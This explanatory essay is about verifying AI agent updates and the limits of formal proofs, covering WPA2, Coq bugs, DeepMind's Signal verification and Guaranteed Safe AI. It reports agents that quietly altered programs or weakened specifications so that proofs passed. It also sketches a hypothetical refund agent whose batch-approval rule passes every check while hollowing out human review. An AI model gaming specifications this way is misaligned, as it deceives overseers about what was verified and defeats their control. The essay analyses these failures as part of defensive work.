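If the capacity is infinite, then for every $m$ there are $2m$ cases that $\mathcal{G}$ can label in every possible way. If coin tosses decide the labels and the agent learns from $m$ examples drawn at random, it sees at most half of the cases and can only guess the rest. On average it therefore gets at least a quarter of all cases wrong, even though some model in $\mathcal{G}$ labels every case correctly.

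Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. A version that consists of one fixed rule has capacity zero, but an agent that can replace it with any other rule has unlimited choice.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two gates. The capacity gate accepts an update only if its models belong to a set with capacity at most $K$, chosen before looking at the validation data. The validation gate requires the measured error to fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. The term $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any model in the set, and $\tau$ is the improvement the owner wants.

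For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2 percentage points and $\tau$ is 1 percentage point. If the measured error falls from 20% to 15%, the old version's true error is at least 18% and the new version's is at most 17%, so the true error has fallen by at least one point.

Because $\varepsilon$ covers the whole set of models, the owner can reuse the same validation data for any number of updates, whereas a confirmation test needs a new sample each time. But covering the whole set can take a lot of data. If the capacity gate admits every deterministic script of up to 1,000 characters from a 256-character alphabet, Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all of these scripts together, requires about 7 million validation claims to reach $\varepsilon = 0.02$ with 95% confidence. Permitting fewer scripts would reduce the data needed but might exclude useful ones.

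An agent that fails the capacity condition loses the guarantee that holds for every distribution, but it may still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than such worst-case bounds predict. The rule works only if the agent can't weaken the gates.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Both tests of the image classifier used the same pool of 49,968 images. Wu and colleagues prove that reusing a pool is valid for measuring accuracy on that pool, as long as the software freezes each candidate before drawing new random images. The tests don't establish accuracy on other images, and an agent could learn the pool's peculiarities from repeated feedback. If the owner always draws test claims from last year's files, she can certify only that the agent has become better at handling last year's claims.

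The mix of claims can also change after the test. Suppose a new version's accuracy is 10 percentage points higher than the old one's on ordinary claims but 30 points lower on claims with doctored photographs. If 5% of claims are doctored, overall accuracy rises by 8 points. If customers discover the weakness and the share rises to 30%, overall accuracy is 2 points lower than the old version's. The update itself may cause this shift by making fraud easier. Wu and colleagues warn that dividing time into periods with separate error budgets doesn't solve the problem.

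Even with fresh data and a stable mix, the guarantee covers only the chosen score. The refund agent's score might count agreement with employees, who may be too generous to regular customers. An update that copies this habit would pass the test. The budget also doesn't protect against the drift Moser and colleagues describe, in which a time-limited score rises with every update while the true score falls.

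Rare, severe failures are especially hard to detect by sampling. If a new version makes a disastrous mistake on one claim in 100,000, a test on 6,500 claims has only about a 6% chance of including one. To show with 95% confidence that such mistakes are no more common than that, the owner would need to test about 300,000 claims and find none. Even if the test does include a disastrous mistake, scoring each decision 0 or 1 counts it the same as any other wrong decision, so five extra correct decisions elsewhere would outweigh it.

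She could measure losses in dollars instead, but the sample size that Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the square of the largest possible difference. Suppose the new version saves 5 dollars per claim on average. If a single decision can change the loss by up to 10,000 dollars in either direction, the first update needs about 28 million claims. If a guard outside the agent limits that change to 500 dollars, the update needs about 70,000 claims.

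## What does a proof leave out?

Suppose the owner has a proof that the refund agent never pays more than 500 dollars without a recorded approval. The proof shows that the system $S$ has the property $\Phi$ in the environment $E$, but she may still be wrong to rely on it, for any of three reasons:

- **The specification gap.** $\Phi$ doesn't express what she wanted.
- **The world-model gap.** The real world doesn't behave like $E$.
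- **The trusted-base gap.** The proof checker, the compiler or the processor has a fault, so the proof is invalid or doesn't apply to the program that actually runs.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, the encryption used by most Wi-Fi networks, although other researchers had proved its key exchange secure years earlier. The proof established that an attacker never learns the key, and this remained true, but it did not establish that users' messages stay secret. The attack made a device install the same key twice, which reset a counter whose values must never repeat. When messages share a key and a counter value, an attacker can often decrypt them without knowing the key.

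An AI agent that writes proofs can also change what it is supposed to prove. Banerjee and colleagues forbid their agents to alter a program while annotating it for the verifier, because agents in earlier work had quietly done so, for example by changing a variable's starting value.

A program that finds the largest number in a list might start with 0 as the largest so far. It would then wrongly return 0 for a list of negative numbers, so nobody could prove it correct. An agent could make the proof succeed by changing the starting value to the first number in the list, but the proof would apply only to the changed program, and the original would still be in use. Earlier checks compared the two programs as text and missed such changes, so Banerjee and colleagues compare their structure.

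An agent can also weaken the specification instead of changing the program. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) points out that Dafny's verifier accepts weakened annotations if nothing else checks them. Suppose "the result is the largest number in the list" becomes "no number in the list is larger than the result". A program that adds up the absolute values of the numbers would then pass.

Lean also lets users define new notation and add axioms. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for checking Lean proofs, warns that a file can therefore compile without proving the intended statement. One of the tools, like L3M, rejects any axiom outside Lean's standard three.

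These checks prevent tampering if the program and specification are stored where the agent can't change them. They wouldn't have helped with WPA2, because the proof established exactly the statement its authors had written.

### Models that don't match the world

Quantum key distribution lets two people agree on a secret key by exchanging very weak pulses of light. Its security proofs rely on the laws of physics and on a model of the equipment. In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues shone bright light into the detectors of two commercial systems and found that they could control what the detectors registered. An eavesdropper could have used this to learn the whole key without leaving a trace. The attack did not invalidate the proofs, because they applied only to detectors that behaved as the model described.

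A model can also allow something that is impossible in reality. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents translated research papers on quantum cryptography into Lean. An agent wrote a protocol that calculated the final key from Alice's and Bob's strings together, although neither of them had access to both. Lean can check a proof about such a protocol, but nobody could carry the protocol out. The researchers found the error when they reviewed the definitions.

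Machines can narrow the world-model gap by comparing the model with observations, as Fulton and Platzer's car does when it measures its brakes. But a monitor can detect mismatches only in the quantities it measures. A monitor that recorded the detectors' output but not the brightness of the incoming light could have missed Lydersen's attack. Someone has to decide which features of the world might matter before there is evidence that they do.

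### Errors in the trusted base

The developers of Coq, a widely used proof checker now called Rocq, keep a public list of bugs that could have made it accept a false theorem. One bug was in a component that speeds up calculations. The component numbered each type's values using a single byte, which allows only 256 numbers. If a user defined a type with more values than that, the component could treat two different values as the same, which was enough to prove a contradiction.

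Errors also occur where verified code meets other software. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once. Most came from false assumptions about the unverified code around the verified parts.

Machines can do a lot to guard against errors in the trusted base, because a proof checker's job is precisely defined. Several people have written independent checkers for Lean, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. Developers can also verify a checker, as Davis and Myreen did for Milawa. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* takes a similar approach to solvers, which search for a solution to a set of constraints or report that none exists. A small verified checker examines the solvers' certificates, and the system lists what each result still depends on.

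Thorough checking takes more computing time. *AXLE* describes a fast tool that assumes Lean's kernel has already checked every statement in a file. A malicious file could insert unchecked statements without the tool detecting them. Slower tools recheck everything. The owner could use the fast tool while her agent is still looking for a proof, and a slower one before the new code can move any money.

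### Verifying Signal in four weeks

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its agents, organised by a system called AlphaProof Code, had verified central parts of the encryption in Signal, a messaging app whose protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes proofs that extend down to machine instructions.

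The agents worked on a compiled version of libsignal, the library that carries out Signal's encryption. A compiler error in the code they covered would therefore have shown up in the proof, so the compiler doesn't belong to the trusted base. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the main stages:

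1. The agents wrote a model in Lean of the processor's instructions, its memory and the way Linux runs programs.
2. Researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
3. The agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled code behaves as specified.
4. The agents audited the result and marked 1% of the code for people to review.

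The work took four weeks. The announcement's text gives more than six million lines of proof, which fits the two figures above, although a short description attached to it mentions only "over three million lines". If the 1% refers to all of this code, people had about 65,000 lines to review.

Libnanews' *Signal* puts the specifications and the machine model, which users have to take on trust, at about 26,000 lines, or one line for roughly every 250 lines of proof. Lean checks the proof, but an error in those 26,000 lines could make the theorem worthless.

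DeepMind tested for such errors by taking two bugs that Signal had fixed long before and putting them back into a copy of the code. In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications aren't empty, since a very weak specification would have allowed both bugs, but it doesn't show that they exclude bugs nobody has thought of. The analysis found no new vulnerabilities.

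The proofs cover conversations between two people. According to Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?*, they leave out group chats, the use of several devices, and some guarantees against attacks by quantum computers. They also assume that some basic cryptographic functions are secure, without checking their code. Tom's Hardware adds that the proofs probably wouldn't reveal a doctored version of the app that copied messages before encrypting them.

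The theorem also applies to only one compiled version, and the next release will be a different program. Earlier proofs about a smaller part of Signal's code run automatically when engineers change the code and report an error if the change breaks an expected invariant, according to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. DeepMind had earlier verification work to build on, so a new project may need more than four weeks. Google hasn't disclosed the cost.

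Other projects report similar speeds. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents proved about 5,100 theorems at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of the verified program. *SafeJIT* (2026) concerns a just-in-time compiler, which generates machine code while it runs. One researcher guided AI agents that wrote both the compiler and its proofs in four weeks. The aim was to prove that the code the compiler generates uses memory safely. Such a proof would cover code that doesn't exist yet, but memory-safe code can still calculate the wrong answer.

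### Deciding what to prove

The DeepMind researchers write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Tom's Hardware quotes them saying that most of their effort went into specifications.

Suppose a specification takes one month to write and its proof takes eleven. If AI makes the proof a hundred times faster, the proof takes about three days, and the specification accounts for 90% of the total time.

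Mistakes in a specification may also be harder to notice when proofs take little human effort. People who spend months on a proof get to know its definitions well, and a step they can't prove often points to a mistake, as R4 did in the refund agent's invariant. Agents that find a proof overnight may get past such a step without anyone learning about the difficulty, especially if they can adjust the definitions.

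Agents can also help write specifications. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, argue that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. Their agents read a software library's code and documentation and extract the rules for using it, such as the order in which a program may call its functions. Deciding which situations the theorem should cover requires these rules. But rules extracted from the code may repeat the code's mistakes, and documentation can be out of date.

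For this reason, DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri opposes letting AI write both the goals and the proofs. He told *Wired* that this is like letting someone write the exam they will take, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

libsignal has a narrow task and runs on a processor whose manual describes every instruction. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, proposes similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the physical world. It calls for three components:

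- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. The world model contains equations for the power lines and a range of possible demand, and the specification forbids overloading a line. Before the system may use a new control program, the verifier has to show that no demand within that range overloads a line. The guarantee may also be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an overload stays below one in a million per year.

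Andrew Dickson raised several objections the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. One is that proofs are about symbols, and symbols can describe most of the physical world only approximately. The dangers people worry about most, such as an engineered virus, depend on biology that nobody can model in enough detail for a proof.

He also argues that accurate laws wouldn't be enough, because a prediction also needs data about the starting state, and nobody can measure a human body or a city completely enough. Small measurement errors can also grow large. If an error of one millimetre doubles every day, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 days.

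Supporters of the proposal, including its co-author Nora Ammann in a 2025 response to critics, accept that every guarantee is relative to a model. They argue that such guarantees are still useful, as they are in other branches of engineering. The model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as what happens falls within the range it allows. Fulton and Platzer's car relied on such a range while the strength of its brakes was still unknown, and a range of starting states can likewise replace an exact measurement.

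This is a good answer for cars and electricity grids, where engineers know the important quantities and can put limits on them. It works less well for Dickson's harder cases, because a wider range leaves fewer permitted actions. For example, a model of the refund agent's customers that allows for every possible reader must include someone who will be electrocuted after reading how to open a television. The verifier could then approve only an agent that never explains how to open one, even to a repairer.

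Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed around these ideas. The programme's original plan combined tools for writing world models and specifications, AI systems that use those tools, and trials in areas such as energy networks, where engineers already have usable models.

### A rule that passes every check

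The refund agent works in a much simpler world, but its specification can still fail to capture the owner's purpose. Suppose the agent notices that claims above 500 dollars wait two days for an employee, and it writes a new rule to collect these claims until ten minutes before closing time and then show them to an employee on one page, with a button that approves them all.

One evening the page lists 40 claims. Examining each for five minutes would take more than three hours, so the employee presses the button and goes home.

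Every check that the owner has set up accepts this rule:

| Check | Why the rule passes |
|---|---|
| Payments above 500 dollars need a recorded approval | The button records an employee's approval for each claim |
| Every customer gets a decision within three days | Decisions now come sooner |
| The fraud flag doesn't affect replies | The rule doesn't use the flag |
| The agent stays within its permissions | It could already send claims to employees |
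| The new version scores at least as well as the old one | The score counts agreement with employees, who now agree to everything |

The owner wanted a person to consider each large refund. Her specification requires a database record, which used to be a good sign that someone had. The rule could also make her world model false. The shield that reserves money for large claims assumes that employees approve at most 2,000 dollars a day, which may have been true only because they examined each claim.

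She could require each claim to stay on screen for a minute before anyone can approve it, but an employee could do something else during that minute. She could also mix in fake claims with obvious faults to see whether employees reject them. That is a better test of attention, though the agent might learn to recognise the fake claims and list them separately.

A second AI model could help her find such problems by searching for rules that pass every check and still change how the shop works. It could report that this rule lets an employee approve 40 claims in a few seconds. It could also suggest a stricter specification and prove that the new rule violates it. But the owner has to decide whether the rule is a problem, because that depends on why she wanted approvals. If a lorry accident had just broken 40 identical televisions, she might be glad to use the button to approve all the claims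 at once.
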